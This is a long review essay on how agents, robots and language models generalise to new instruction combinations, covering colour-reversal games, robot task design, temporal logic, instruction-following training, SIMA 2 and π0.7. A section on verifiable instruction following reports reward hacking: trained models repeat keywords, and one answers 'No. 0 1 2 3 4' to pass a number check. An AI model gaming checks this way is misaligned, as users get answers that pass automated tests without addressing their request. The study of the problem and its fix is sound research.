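It is well established that this agent fails the colour games when given only a description. Each score is an average over five training runs, and the 95% confidence intervals for description alone run from −96% to −88% on picking up and from −93% to −59% on pushing off. Both intervals are well below zero, and further still below the scores with the switch.

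The scores with the switch are much less precise. The interval runs from 42% to 95% on the push-off game from examples and from 50% to 85% on the pick-up game from language, so the experiment can't show which cue works better. Lampinen and McClelland also left some randomness in the agent's choice of moves during the test because it could otherwise get stuck repeating a wrong move, which means the new task representation was not entirely right.

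The intervals cover only the variation between training runs, since red and blue were the held-out pair every time. The agent had just four other pairs from which to learn what "second" means. Hill's agent became much better at new negative instructions after training with "not" on more nouns. Practice with dozens of reversed colour pairs might similarly have made the position rule easier to learn than a long list of exceptions. Lampinen and McClelland did not test this, so their result shows only that clear language can fail after narrow training.

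The scores depend on when training stops, because performance on held-out tasks changes during training. They measured the pick-up score at the point where the agent did best on the held-out push-off game, and the push-off score where it did best on pick-up, provided that it scored above 95% on every training task. They argue that this is fair because the task being scored never influences its own stopping point. But both held-out tasks reverse the same two colours, so a good stopping point for one is likely to be good for the other. An engineer with no reversed red-blue task to check against might get lower scores. The stopping method can't explain why descriptions fail, since it would tend to raise their scores too.

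The most important difference between the agents is their training. Both played the same 18 tasks, but the agent with the switch also learned which tasks were reversals of which. Someone had to identify those pairs and label the change. Lampinen and McClelland acknowledge this as a limitation and would like future systems to discover relationships between tasks for themselves. The comparison shows that an agent can make good use of explicit information about how tasks are related, and that the agent without the switch did not work out the relationship from the descriptions. It doesn't establish that transforming an old task is inherently better than reading a new description.

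### Reversals with more tasks and pretrained language

Descriptions worked much better in a later experiment. Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, trained networks on simple laboratory tasks, such as pointing towards the stronger of two stimuli. Some tasks reverse others, such as pointing towards the weaker stimulus instead. Pretrained language models turned the written instructions into vectors, which a recurrent network used to choose its response.

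Each network trained on 45 of 50 tasks before its first attempt at the other five. The best design averaged 83% correct on new tasks, compared with 39% for a network that received an arbitrary code for each task instead of an instruction. When Riveland and Pouget held out several tasks from the same family at once, the best designs still scored 71% and 72%. The best designs' scores fell the most when the networks received the instruction for a different task, so those designs were using the instructions.

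These averages cover all kinds of task, so they don't show how the networks did on reversals alone. The networks also learned from correct answers rather than rewards. Still, the results make it unlikely that reversed instructions always cause failure. Pretraining on language probably helped, because the best designs used models already trained to represent the meaning of whole sentences. But a network that received only how many times each word appeared in an instruction also reached 64%. With 45 related tasks, even seeing "weaker" instead of "stronger" can be informative.

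Riveland and Pouget also tried using a known reversal to construct an unknown one, as the switch does. They took the code for "choose the weaker" with one type of stimulus, subtracted the code for "choose the stronger" with that type, and added the code for "choose the stronger" with another type. This raised the score of the network without language from 39% to 60%, and the same arithmetic worked much better with instruction vectors.

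### Learning more than the task requires

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) connects such failures to a broader problem. It argues that neural networks mostly learn what their current task requires, even when the same experience contains information useful for another task. The term comes from experiments with rats in mazes. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed, but when they were later hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the food or water they needed.

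Lampinen and colleagues tested agents in the same way, placing 20 objects in each of many mazes. In training, they told the agent to go to 15 of the objects and never used the other five as goals, although the agent often walked past them. It learned to reach the 15 from new starting points but did much worse when told to go to one of the other five, whether it had learned by reinforcement or by imitation. Both kinds of training also required the agent to predict or reconstruct what it observed, so it had not simply ignored the objects.

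The researchers then gave the agent recordings of its own earlier episodes that contained the information it needed. Its performance improved significantly but remained far below the level it reached on trained goals. A program picked out the relevant episodes, whereas a practical agent would have to find them itself. The agent trained by reinforcement learning benefited only if its training episodes had several goals in the same maze, which gave it practice in using what it had just seen.

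This work adds a second kind of failure to the explanation. In the maze, the agent lacks information that it once had in view, and a recording can restore it. In the colour games, the instruction and the screen already contain everything the agent needs. Recordings of earlier red-blue games would show red earning points every time, so the agent would still have to reverse what it saw. Both failures occur because training gave the agents no reason to prepare for a different goal, so the maze agent never learned the way to certain objects and the colour-game agent never learned to treat blue as good.

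Language models show a closer parallel to the red habit. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on descriptions of invented celebrities. The name always came before the description for one group, while the other group appeared in both orders. They then gave the model descriptions from the first group and asked it to choose the matching names. Its accuracy was close to zero because it chose names that had been answers in training, whatever the description. When the researchers put the same facts in the prompt instead, the model got nearly all the names right. Training also worked when they first had a model draw inferences from the facts, including reversed versions, and added these to the training data.

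Reasoning before answering helps less with such reversals than with other inferences. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step about facts from its training. The model became much better at inferences that combine several facts, even with a separate set of facts it had not practised reasoning about. To find a name from a description, it learned to recall names one at a time and check whether each fitted the description, which uses each fact in the direction it was learned. This worked better than answering directly, but the model often made mistakes when checking and still did much worse than when the facts were in the prompt.

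## Which combinations of words and tasks must training cover?

Lampinen and McClelland's agent chose the wrong colour when told "pick up, red, blue, second", although it had practised with each of those words. Practising every combination would prevent such failures, but each part added to an instruction multiplies the number of combinations. A robot that puts one of four objects into one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons has 64 possible tasks. Adding a choice of four tables raises this to 256. Engineers therefore need to know which combinations training can leave out.

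### Three sources of error

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, studied this with a simulated robot arm that learns by imitation. They derived an upper limit on how much worse a policy can do on the test instructions than on the training instructions:

gap ≤ M × (part shift + combination shift + situation shift)

The gap is a difference in loss, which measures how badly the policy predicts the correct actions. M is the largest possible loss. Each shift is the sum of the absolute differences between how often each case occurs in training and in the test. It ranges from 0 (no difference) to 2 (no overlap).

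- Part shift concerns single values. It is high if the test often asks for the blue container and training rarely or never did.
- Combination shift concerns what accompanies a value. It is high if the mug always went into the red container in training and now has to go into the blue one.
- Situation shift concerns what happens under a given instruction. It is high if the robot meets unfamiliar scenes while carrying the instruction out, or if the correct actions differ from those in training.

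Training on every word once removes the part shift but not the combination shift. Suppose the robot trains on four tasks: object 0 with container 0 and button 0, object 1 with container 1 and button 1, and so on up to 3. Each object, container and button appears in a quarter of training and a quarter of a test on all 64 tasks, so the part shift is zero. But object 0 always comes with container 0 and button 0 in training, while in the test it appears equally often with each of the 16 pairs of a container and a button. The combination shift is 15/16 for the familiar pair plus 1/16 for each of the other 15, which makes 1.875 out of a possible 2. Policies trained on four tasks succeeded in less than 1% of attempts at the other 60.

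### Sixteen tasks instead of 64

Wang and colleagues then chose 16 tasks with an orthogonal array, a tool from the design of experiments, so that every pair of values occurs exactly once. One set with this property follows from a simple rule, in which "mod 4" means the remainder after division by 4:

button = (object + container) mod 4

The table gives the button for each object and container:

| | Container 0 | Container 1 | Container 2 | Container 3 |
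|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Object 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Object 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Object 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Every row and every column contains each button once, so each object and each container occurs with every button. With this set, the robot never practises the combination of object 2, container 3 and button 0. But it does practise each pair in that combination: it puts object 2 into container 3 before pressing button 1, puts object 2 into container 2 before pressing button 0, and puts object 1 into container 3 before pressing button 0.

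After training on 16 tasks that covered every pair, policies succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48. Policies trained on all 64 tasks succeeded in 78.6% of attempts overall, so leaving out three quarters of the tasks barely reduced success. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the 16 tasks worked better than training on all 64, probably because each task received more demonstrations.

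The bound doesn't fully explain this success, because the combination shift for the 16-task set is still 1.5, as it would be for many sets of 16 tasks that miss some of the pairs. The number of familiar pairs predicts success better. Wang and colleagues tried 55 training sets and counted how many of each held-out task's three pairs had occurred in training. Among training sets of the same size, held-out tasks with more familiar pairs generally had higher success rates, especially when the policy had trained on 12 tasks or fewer.

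Pairs are probably enough here because the parts are independent, so the right button doesn't depend on the object. Wang and colleagues expect that longer tasks may require training on some combinations of three or more parts. The share of combinations that training must cover also depends on the size of the vocabulary. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), training always covered a third of the combinations, but success on the rest was 85.1% with 17 words and 29% with 11.

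Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about language. The policy received each part of the instruction as a separate code, as Oh's skill network did, so it never had to pick the parts out of a sentence. The second is that the demonstrations came from a motion-planning program. In a smaller test with human demonstrations, policies trained on nine of 27 tasks did about equally well on new and familiar tasks, but their success rates were only 13% on new tasks and 12% on familiar ones.

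### Missing skills or missing connections?

A robot that fails on a new combination may lack a skill, or it may have the skill but not use it when it should. To find out which, Wang and colleagues took a policy trained on the four tasks with matching numbers and briefly trained it further on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks. Its success rate on the other 60 tasks rose from 0.4% to 54.7%. A policy trained from scratch on the same number of demonstrations did much worse.

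The policy must therefore have already had most of the grasping, placing and pressing skills it needed, but it had not learned which part of the instruction controls which step. In the original four tasks, the object's number also gives the container and the button, so a policy could ignore the other two parts of the instruction and still succeed every time. The colour games had the same kind of ambiguity, since the position rule and the red rule both fitted everything in training.

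The policy had seen one demonstration of every task in the test, so the 54.7% is not a zero-shot result. Further training on only the 16-task set gives stronger evidence for new tasks, because it also raised success on tasks the policy had never seen. With 16 or 32 demonstrations in total, that set worked better than tasks chosen at random. However, the extra training lowered success on the original four tasks. It could also harm a policy that had already learned from the 16-task set, probably because the policy overfitted to the few new demonstrations.

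### When one part depends on another

In another task, the robot puts one object into a container and then a second object into a different container. The instruction names both objects but only the second container. The robot may put the first object in any container except that one, so its first placement depends on a part of the instruction that it carries out later.

Wang and colleagues trained the robot on 12 of 36 such tasks each time, varying how many of the 12 possible pairs of first object and second container those tasks included. With more pairs, the robot succeeded more often on held-out tasks and put the first object into the reserved container less often. With only four pairs, it also often failed to pick up the first object, probably because it had learned false links between the two objects. Even when the training tasks included every object and container, they also had to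 show how the first placement depends on the second container.

The robot performed better on the training tasks when they covered fewer pairs, probably because it saw more demonstrations of each, so an engineer who relied on that performance would have been misled.

### Familiar objects in new places

A simpler task produced a complete failure. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, placed an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker on a simulated table and told a robot arm to grasp one of them. The table had five small regions. Each object appeared in three of them during training and in the other two only in the test. The robot ran on SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. The table gives the percentage of 100 attempts:

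| Outcome | Trained object-region pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Grasped the right object | 44 | 0 |
| Grasped any object | 57 | 31 |
| Arm ended near the right object | 100 | 2 |

The share of pairs in training can't explain why this robot did so much worse than Wang's. Emukpere and colleagues trained on 15 of the 25 object-region pairs (60%). In a version of Wang's task without buttons, training on eight of the 16 object-container pairs (50%) was enough for success on new pairs to level off.

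The more important difference is probably where the new combination occurs. Wang's instructions named both the object and the container, while Emukpere's named only the object, and the region was part of the scene. "Grasp the apple" was a familiar instruction, so the part shift and the combination shift were both zero, and the whole failure came from situation shift. Moving to one of the five objects at random would have put the arm near the right one about 20% of the time. The actual rate of 2% suggests that the policy had learned to look for each object only in its usual regions, which is a scene shortcut.

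The two studies' policies also differed: Wang's was trained from scratch and received separate codes, while SmolVLA was pretrained and received sentences. Even in familiar regions, SmolVLA grasped the right object in only 44% of attempts, though its arm always ended near that object. Emukpere and colleagues did not vary the number of regions per object, so it is unclear whether training with four regions would have helped. A design like Wang's, with position as another factor, would test this directly.

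Covering more positions was not enough. When objects could appear anywhere on the table, SmolVLA succeeded in 2% of attempts after training on 10,000 demonstrations and 1% after 100,000. Emukpere and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to choosing the wrong target, because it succeeded in 15% of attempts when only one object was on the table. But 15% is also low, so grasping an object in an arbitrary position must have been difficult too.

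### What can a model solve by adding up familiar parts?

The kernel theory that Lippl and Stachenfeld developed gives a more exact account of how far familiar parts can take a model. If an input has only two components and the pair is new, the model's response is just the sum of the values it learned for each:

response = f₁(first component) + f₂(second component)

This is enough to put items in order. A model that has learned that A ranks above B and B above C can compare A with C by giving each item a value for its rank and subtracting one value from the other. The same method works for any new pair.

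It is not enough to judge whether two items belong to the same group. Suppose A, B and C form one group and D, E and F another. The model has never seen A with C or D with F, which belong together, or A with F or D with C, which don't. Its responses have to satisfy this equation, because both sides contain the same four values:

[f₁(A) + f₂(C)] + [f₁(D) + f₂(F)] = [f₁(A) + f₂(F)] + [f₁(D) + f₂(C)]

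A correct model would give a high response to both pairs on the left and a low response to both pairs on the right. Two high numbers can't have the same sum as two low ones, so the model gets at least one pair wrong, no matter how many other pairs it has trained on.

Deep networks can solve tasks in which a cue determines which feature matters, but their success depends heavily on which combinations training covers. Lippl and Stachenfeld used two features with six values each, three indicating one answer and three the other. They withheld from training some of the pairs in which the first feature indicated one given answer and the second indicated the other. When they withheld all nine such pairs, the cue alone predicted the right answer in two thirds of the training examples, and the networks did worse than chance on the withheld pairs. When they withheld only four, the cue alone predicted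 the right answer in 9/16 of the training examples, and the networks did better than chance.

Wang's task has a similar structure if the stage of the task is the cue. The object matters while the robot is reaching, the container while it is placing, and the button while it is pressing. By this reasoning, even the four tasks with matching numbers contain everything the robot needs, since they include every object, container and button at the stage where it matters. Training on them fails because the three numbers always match, so a policy can use the wrong number at any stage and still act correctly on the training tasks.

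Lippl and Stachenfeld also calculated how much partial memorisation distorts a model's answers. When a model learns to add two numbers, its answers to new sums are too small by a factor *m*:

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here *S* is the weight of each individual number in the model's internal representation. It is at most 1/2, and less if the model also represents pairs. *p* is how many of the numbers appeared in training with every other number. If *S* is 0.4 and only 0 appeared with every number, *m* is 0.67 and the model answers about 3.3 to "3 + 2". If three numbers did, *m* rises to 0.86 and the answer to about 4.3. Image-recognition networks trained on a version of this task made the same kind of error, which shrank with broader training. Memorisation can also be harmless. According to *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026), models with almost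 additive representations can remember exceptions without losing the general relation, if training includes no explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

The proofs apply to models whose internal representations stay fixed during training. Most neural networks can change their representations, and Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test very large networks.

### Does scale remove the limit?

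Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained plain feedforward networks on tasks built from modules. Each task adds up the weights of a few modules and applies a nonlinear step to the result, so its output is not just the sum of the modules' separate outputs. With more training tasks and larger networks, performance on held-out tasks became almost perfect. The number of training tasks required grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. The same pattern held for policies in a grid world, and for tasks described by sentences, lists of modules or examples. They also proved that a network can represent all the tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules.

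Larger networks still needed suitable training tasks. Every module had to appear in training, and the modules could not be split into groups that never appeared together. If a robot puts fruit only into red and blue containers, and tools only into green and yellow ones, its training is consistent with several rules for putting fruit into a green container. Wang's four tasks with matching numbers are an extreme case, because each object appears with only one container and one button. Performance on new tasks also fell when some modules appeared rarely, but not when a few appeared very often.

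Emukpere's study suggests that linking the combinations in this way is not enough for a robot. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training, so any two objects shared at least one region. The robot still failed on every held-out pair of object and region.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated the amount of data from its variety in image recognition. Models recognised new combinations of concepts better when training covered more combinations, but not when it only included more images. Greater coverage led the models to represent each combination as a sum of parts, one per concept. Uselis and colleagues proved that this structure allows perfect generalisation from only a few combinations, though pretrained models such as CLIP appeared to have it only in part.

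Scale may help less when one part of a task uses the result of another. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) gave small Transformers a string of letters and a sequence of functions to apply to it. In one version, each function replaced every letter according to a fixed table. The models trained on 80% of the possible sequences. Those that learned to give only the final answer scored zero on new sequences, even those with just two functions. Models that also learned to write out each intermediate result scored almost perfectly. The researchers found similar patterns in a larger model with 12 layers, which is still tiny by current standards.

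Models that gave only the final answer did much better with functions such as sorting letters or finding the most common one. But different sequences of these functions can have the same effect. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most common letter gives the same result as doing the two in the opposite order. Accuracy was 70% when every test sequence had such an equivalent in training and 4% when none did. So a held-out instruction can contain a new combination of words without requiring new behaviour. Even for models that wrote out the steps, accuracy fell when functions appeared in positions where they had been rare in training.

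A robot can observe some of its intermediate results. Once it has grasped an object, its camera shows the object in the gripper, and the next step can start from there. This may help explain why Wang's robot could combine three familiar steps while Pruthi's models could not combine two functions without writing anything down.

Working in steps also has theoretical support. If a task has *T* steps with *D* choices at each, there are *D*^*T* possible tasks, which for five steps and ten choices is 100,000. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) proves that training on roughly *D* tasks, times a slowly growing factor, can be enough to generalise to all of them. In experiments on parity (whether a count is odd or even), Transformers generalised this well only when they reasoned step by step.

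### Giving the robot one step at a time

Wang and colleagues also tested a policy that receives only the part of the instruction it currently needs. A program tracks the robot's progress and gives the policy the object, then the container, then the button. The bound no longer includes combination shift, because the policy never sees how the parts combine. It still includes situation shift, because earlier steps affect what the robot sees later. With a perfect tracker, this policy did well on new pick-place-press tasks even when it had trained on few combinations.

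The same policy could not solve the task with two containers. When it placed the first object, its input did not specify which container the second object needed, and more training could not supply that information. A policy that received the whole instruction put the first object in the reserved container much less often. A planner could solve the problem by passing on a fuller step, such as "put the mug in any container except the blue one", but it would first have to detect that the steps depend on each other.

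Fuller descriptions of steps can also help. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Instruct Your Robot*, observed that a label such as "open the drawer" leaves out spatial relations and intermediate goals. They used a vision-language model to label existing demonstrations with descriptions of the movement, the scene, the arm's position or the step's purpose. A second model then supplied such descriptions while the robot worked. Success on kitchen tasks rose by 5 percentage points, and the robot could carry out longer tasks when it received a new prompt for each subgoal. No type of description was best for every task.

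### Translating instructions into temporal logic

Another approach is to translate the instruction into linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what must happen over time. Its formulas consist of statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is holding the crate", joined by operators like "not", "and", "eventually", "always" and "until". For example, "¬red U green" means the robot has to reach a green region and stay out of red ones until it does.

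As Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, a formula has an exact meaning and shows how the task is built up, and a program can compute the reward from it. An agent of this kind carries out a new formula as follows:

1. A program converts the formula into an automaton, a set of states that record how much of the task is done.
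2. It searches the automaton for ways to complete the task, and lists what has to become true at each step and what the agent must avoid.
3. The policy receives one or more of these steps and chooses actions.
4. When the required event occurs, the automaton moves to its next state, and the policy receives an updated list.

Researchers disagree about how many steps the policy should see. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) argue in *One Subgoal at a Time* that it should see only one, because it then can't encounter an unfamiliar sequence of steps. Where the robot's sensors allow it, they also replace the colours of regions with two categories, "reach" and "avoid", so what the policy learns about one colour applies to all of them. EMMA similarly replaced a dog or a queen with its role. On a set of complicated navigation tasks, the agent from *One Subgoal at a Time* succeeded in 98% of attempts,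 compared with 87% for DeepLTL, an earlier agent whose policy sees the sequence of steps ahead.

Jackermeier and colleagues tested the weakness of this approach by changing the navigation world so that all green regions disappear once the robot enters a purple one. Suppose the task is to visit either a purple or a yellow region and then a green one. A policy that sees only the first goal may choose purple, which makes the green goal impossible. On three tasks that required looking ahead, Guo's agent succeeded in 49% to 65% of attempts, while Jackermeier's agent, which uses attention to take later goals into account, succeeded in 92% to 94%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that solving one goal at a time can miss a solution, but when their agent did succeed, it often finished in fewer steps.

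Jackermeier's agent also handled new combinations of conditions. In a simulated warehouse, it trained on conditions that joined at most two events, such as carrying a crate and being in region A. It then succeeded in 77% to 97% of attempts at tasks whose conditions joined three events.

These agents start with a correct formula and a program that detects which events are true at any moment, so they avoid the problem of grounding. But someone still has to turn ordinary language into formulas. Language models can do this, though they occasionally write invalid formulas. *LTLCodeGen* (2025) addresses this by having the model write code that generates the formula.

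*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) points out that a valid formula can still be the wrong one. Suppose someone tells a robot not to touch the vase until the bell rings. The obvious translation, "¬touch U bell", also requires the bell to ring at some point, so a robot that never touches the vase still fails if the bell never rings. A formula can also refer only to events that someone has defined in advance, so it can't express the "gently" in "put the vase down gently" unless one of those events covers gentleness.

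## How well do agents built on pretrained models carry out new instructions?

Pretrained models are trained on a huge number of sentences containing words like "gently", "vase" and "ladle". An agent built on such a model therefore starts with word meanings it didn't have to learn from rewards, and with facts such as vases being breakable.

*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces this approach to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 was the first model that could translate, answer trivia questions and do many other tasks without separate training for each. Lee thinks robotics reached the same point in 2023 with RT-2, for which Google trained a model of language and images to output robot actions directly.

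In software, language-model agents now routinely carry out new tasks from a description. Code is text, so pretraining covers the agents' actions as well as the words of their instructions. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents to write code that passes a verifier, a program that checks whether code provably meets its specification. The agents improved on all three benchmarks kept out of training. On one, which used a programming language (Rust) and a verifier that were both absent from the reinforcement learning, the success rate for writing code rose from 17.2% to 36.6%. However, pretraining almost certainly included plenty of Rust, so the language was not new to the model.

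### Does practice with some instructions help with others?

A language model that answers requests is also a policy whose actions are pieces of text. Developers often train it by reinforcement learning on constraints that a program can check, such as using a certain word at least five times. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training helps with new kinds of constraint in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. The standard test, IFEval, has only 25 kinds, and many models already scored above 80% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new kinds, such as writing two statements for every question, for a test called IFBench. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

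They then trained several models on the IFEval constraints and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench. For each request, the model wrote 16 answers, a program checked which constraints each one met, and the algorithm made the better-scoring answers more likely. These are the percentages for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

| Unseen constraints | Before training | After training |
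|---|---|---|
| All of IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| On words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| On sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| On format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| On counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |

So the training transferred, though unevenly. Pyatkin and colleagues chose the 29 constraints to teach basic operations like copying and counting, which many of the test constraints also need. Much of the improvement may therefore come from using practised operations in new ways.

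Models had more trouble with numbers outside their training range, as expected from Kirk's ranking of difficulties. For example, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on exactly those values, and often better.

The same training also made answers worse. One prompt asked by how much a flower shop should cut its prices, and required certain keywords and at least 972 words. A trained model repeated the keywords over and over. Pyatkin and colleagues added a second reward for answers that a separate model rated highly. This restored most of the lost quality on a general test of chat answers, but the IFBench score fell to 30, which erased most of the improvement on unseen constraints.

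*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in five small models. Training on checkable constraints raised their average IFBench score from 26.98 to 44.93, but their average answer quality, rated from 1 to 10 by another language model, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Much larger models have the same weakness. When a request required the answer to include exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed the check.

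Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by measuring how well an answer fits the request without its constraints. Their measure, ℓ, is the average log-probability that the original model gives to each piece of the answer when it sees only the request. They compare ℓ with two reference values. The lower one, ℓ₀, comes from the original model's answer to the request with constraints, and the upper one, ℓ₁, from its answer to the request alone. When ℓ₀ is the smaller of the two, the reward works like this:

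- If ℓ is below ℓ₀, the answer earns only the reward for meeting constraints.
- If ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, it earns a small bonus as well, provided that it meets at least one constraint.
- If ℓ is above ℓ₁, it earns nothing, because repetitive text is very predictable and would otherwise score well.

With this reward, the average IFBench score rose to 34.64, less than half the improvement from ordinary training, but quality stayed at 4.59. The models also did better on instructions that a program can't check. Yoon and colleagues made 45 comparisons with the original models, using three tests scored against a list of criteria. Models trained with the new reward scored higher than the originals in 40 of them, while those trained only on checkable constraints did so in 14.

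Other studies also find that what the reward measures limits how well training transfers to new tasks. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning on checkable format constraints averaged 56.74 on three unrelated benchmarks, barely above the 56.41 it averaged without that training. A model rewarded for meeting broader criteria, on requests rewritten to suit them, averaged 62.72. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a small model trained on requests with a median of 19 expert-written criteria per request improved by 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points on two outside tests. One of those tests involved conversations with several turns, although all the training requests were single messages. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that when a program checks the answers during training, open-ended answers soon stop improving, whatever the training requests are.

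A program that checks only whether a response meets the instruction's constraints gives the same reward to a good answer and to a string of keywords that meets them. Reinforcement learning with this reward can therefore teach a pretrained model to stop answering the question, even when it is able to.

### How SIMA 2 learned to act

Game-playing agents and robots need actions that pretraining barely covers. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 plays 3D games through the same interface as a person, with the screen as input and the keyboard and mouse as output. It is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast Gemini model, that DeepMind trained to write its key presses and mouse movements as text. A program converts this text into real commands. As *SIMA 2* describes, the training had several parts:

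1. The agent learned to imitate people playing in ten environments, seven of them commercial games. Some players acted freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving live instructions and the other controlling the character, so that the instruction really did cause the action. DeepMind mixed in Gemini's ordinary training data to preserve the model's other abilities.
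2. Recordings of play don't include the player's thoughts. DeepMind therefore used Gemini Pro, a larger model, to add reasoning and dialogue to a small number of good recordings, based on what the player could see at the time.
3. The agent then practised by reinforcement learning. Each task consisted of a saved moment in a game, an instruction, and a program that checked the result.

The added reasoning lets the agent restate an unfamiliar instruction in terms closer to its training. When a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it first wrote that this meant the red house down the street, and then went there.

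In the ten training environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and almost as often as experienced human players. The comparison with humans somewhat favors the agent because the players had to meet the same time limits, some as short as three seconds, and did better without them. SIMA 2 was still weak at combat, which includes hunting deer that run away.

### Games it had never played

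DeepMind used two held-out games, Minecraft and ASKA (a game about building a Viking village), to test whether the agent could cope with new menus, rules and graphics. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in both. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 completed only two types of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. The agent tried each task from 15 different starting worlds, and a category apparently counts toward the 26 even if the agent failed from most of them, so 26 of 50 is not a success rate.

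To find out how hard these tasks are, DeepMind recruited video game players who had never played Minecraft or ASKA. The players read instructions on the controls and basic rules, and DeepMind counted only their first attempts, because people learn a game's rules within two or three tasks. They succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 of the Minecraft tasks and 32% on 25 ASKA tasks.

DeepMind concludes that the agent is approaching the level of a person playing such a game for the first time, but warns against comparing the scores too closely. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly. The human scores also cover only a subset of the tasks. Still, they show that a player can understand an instruction and score low in an unfamiliar game, since these people presumably understood theirs.

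SIMA 2 also played the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, an adventure game it had not trained on, while a person gave it instructions. It had to clear slime with a suction tool that none of its training games contained. From the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen, the agent inferred that it should hold down the left mouse button. It could use this two-word hint because Gemini had already been trained on text, whereas EMMA and txt2π needed many training games to learn how to use a written description of the rules.

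### Knowledge without control

DeepMind also tested Gemini models without the game training in the ten training environments. Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and Pro on 7.0%, even though the researchers worked hard on prompts to get valid commands from them. The models could have described how to chop down a tree, but they couldn't reliably turn that description into the right mouse movements at the right moments.

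SIMA 1 had the opposite problem. It had learned to control characters in many of the same games, but its vocabulary was limited to the words in its training annotations. In ASKA it often could not recognise a campfire, although it had encountered campfires in other games. Knowledge or control alone was therefore not enough for unfamiliar games, and an agent with both did much better.

This comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 also differ in their training data and in whether they can reason in text. The scores for untuned Gemini come from games in which SIMA 2 had practised. Scores for untuned Gemini in Minecraft would show more directly how much control SIMA 2 carried over from other games.

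Learning to act also made the model lose some of its knowledge. After training, SIMA 2 scored lower than the original Gemini by 8% on a coding test, 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a test of graduate-level science, in relative terms. DeepMind calls these losses modest, and they are small compared with those of some other models, which could no longer hold a conversation after training only on actions.

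For harder instructions, DeepMind had Gemini Pro watch the game and send short instructions to SIMA 2. In one demonstration, a user said "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you" and then "Go right", and the combined agent went left. This reversal is easier than the one in the colour games, because Gemini Pro can reverse the instruction in words and send SIMA 2 an ordinary instruction to go left, so SIMA 2 doesn't have to go against its usual response. One demonstration isn't enough to tell how often the method works.

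SIMA 2 can improve in a new game by practising, but its results are then no longer zero-shot. In the game ASKA, Gemini proposed tasks and scored the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the scored attempts. On one fixed set of tasks, the agent passed fewer than a quarter at first and eventually all of them. The same Gemini-based scoring was used for both training and evaluation, so an independent check would make these results more convincing.

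### Robots that receive more than a sentence

Robot control is even harder to learn from text, because a gripper has to close on a real object. The American company Physical Intelligence released its robot model π0.7 in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues describe it in *π0.7* as a vision-language-action model with about 5 billion parameters. Most of these parameters belong to Gemma 3, a pretrained Google model that processes images and text. A smaller network of 860 million parameters produces the movements, 50 time steps at a time.

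Earlier models in the series received a short description of the task. π0.7 receives a richer prompt, *C*, in place of the sentence *l*:

π(a | o, C), where C = (task, current step, subgoal images, episode information, control mode)

The task might be "peel vegetables" and the current step "pick up the peeler". The episode information gives the speed of the recording, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. The control mode determines whether the model outputs joint positions or the position of the gripper.

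Large collections of robot data contain clumsy and failed attempts as well as good ones, and a model trained on all of them without labels learns a mixture of good and bad behaviour. With the episode information as labels, the model can learn from failed attempts without imitating them, and users then ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. When Ai and colleagues trained models to fold laundry, adding lower-quality recordings helped the models trained with labels but could harm those trained without them.

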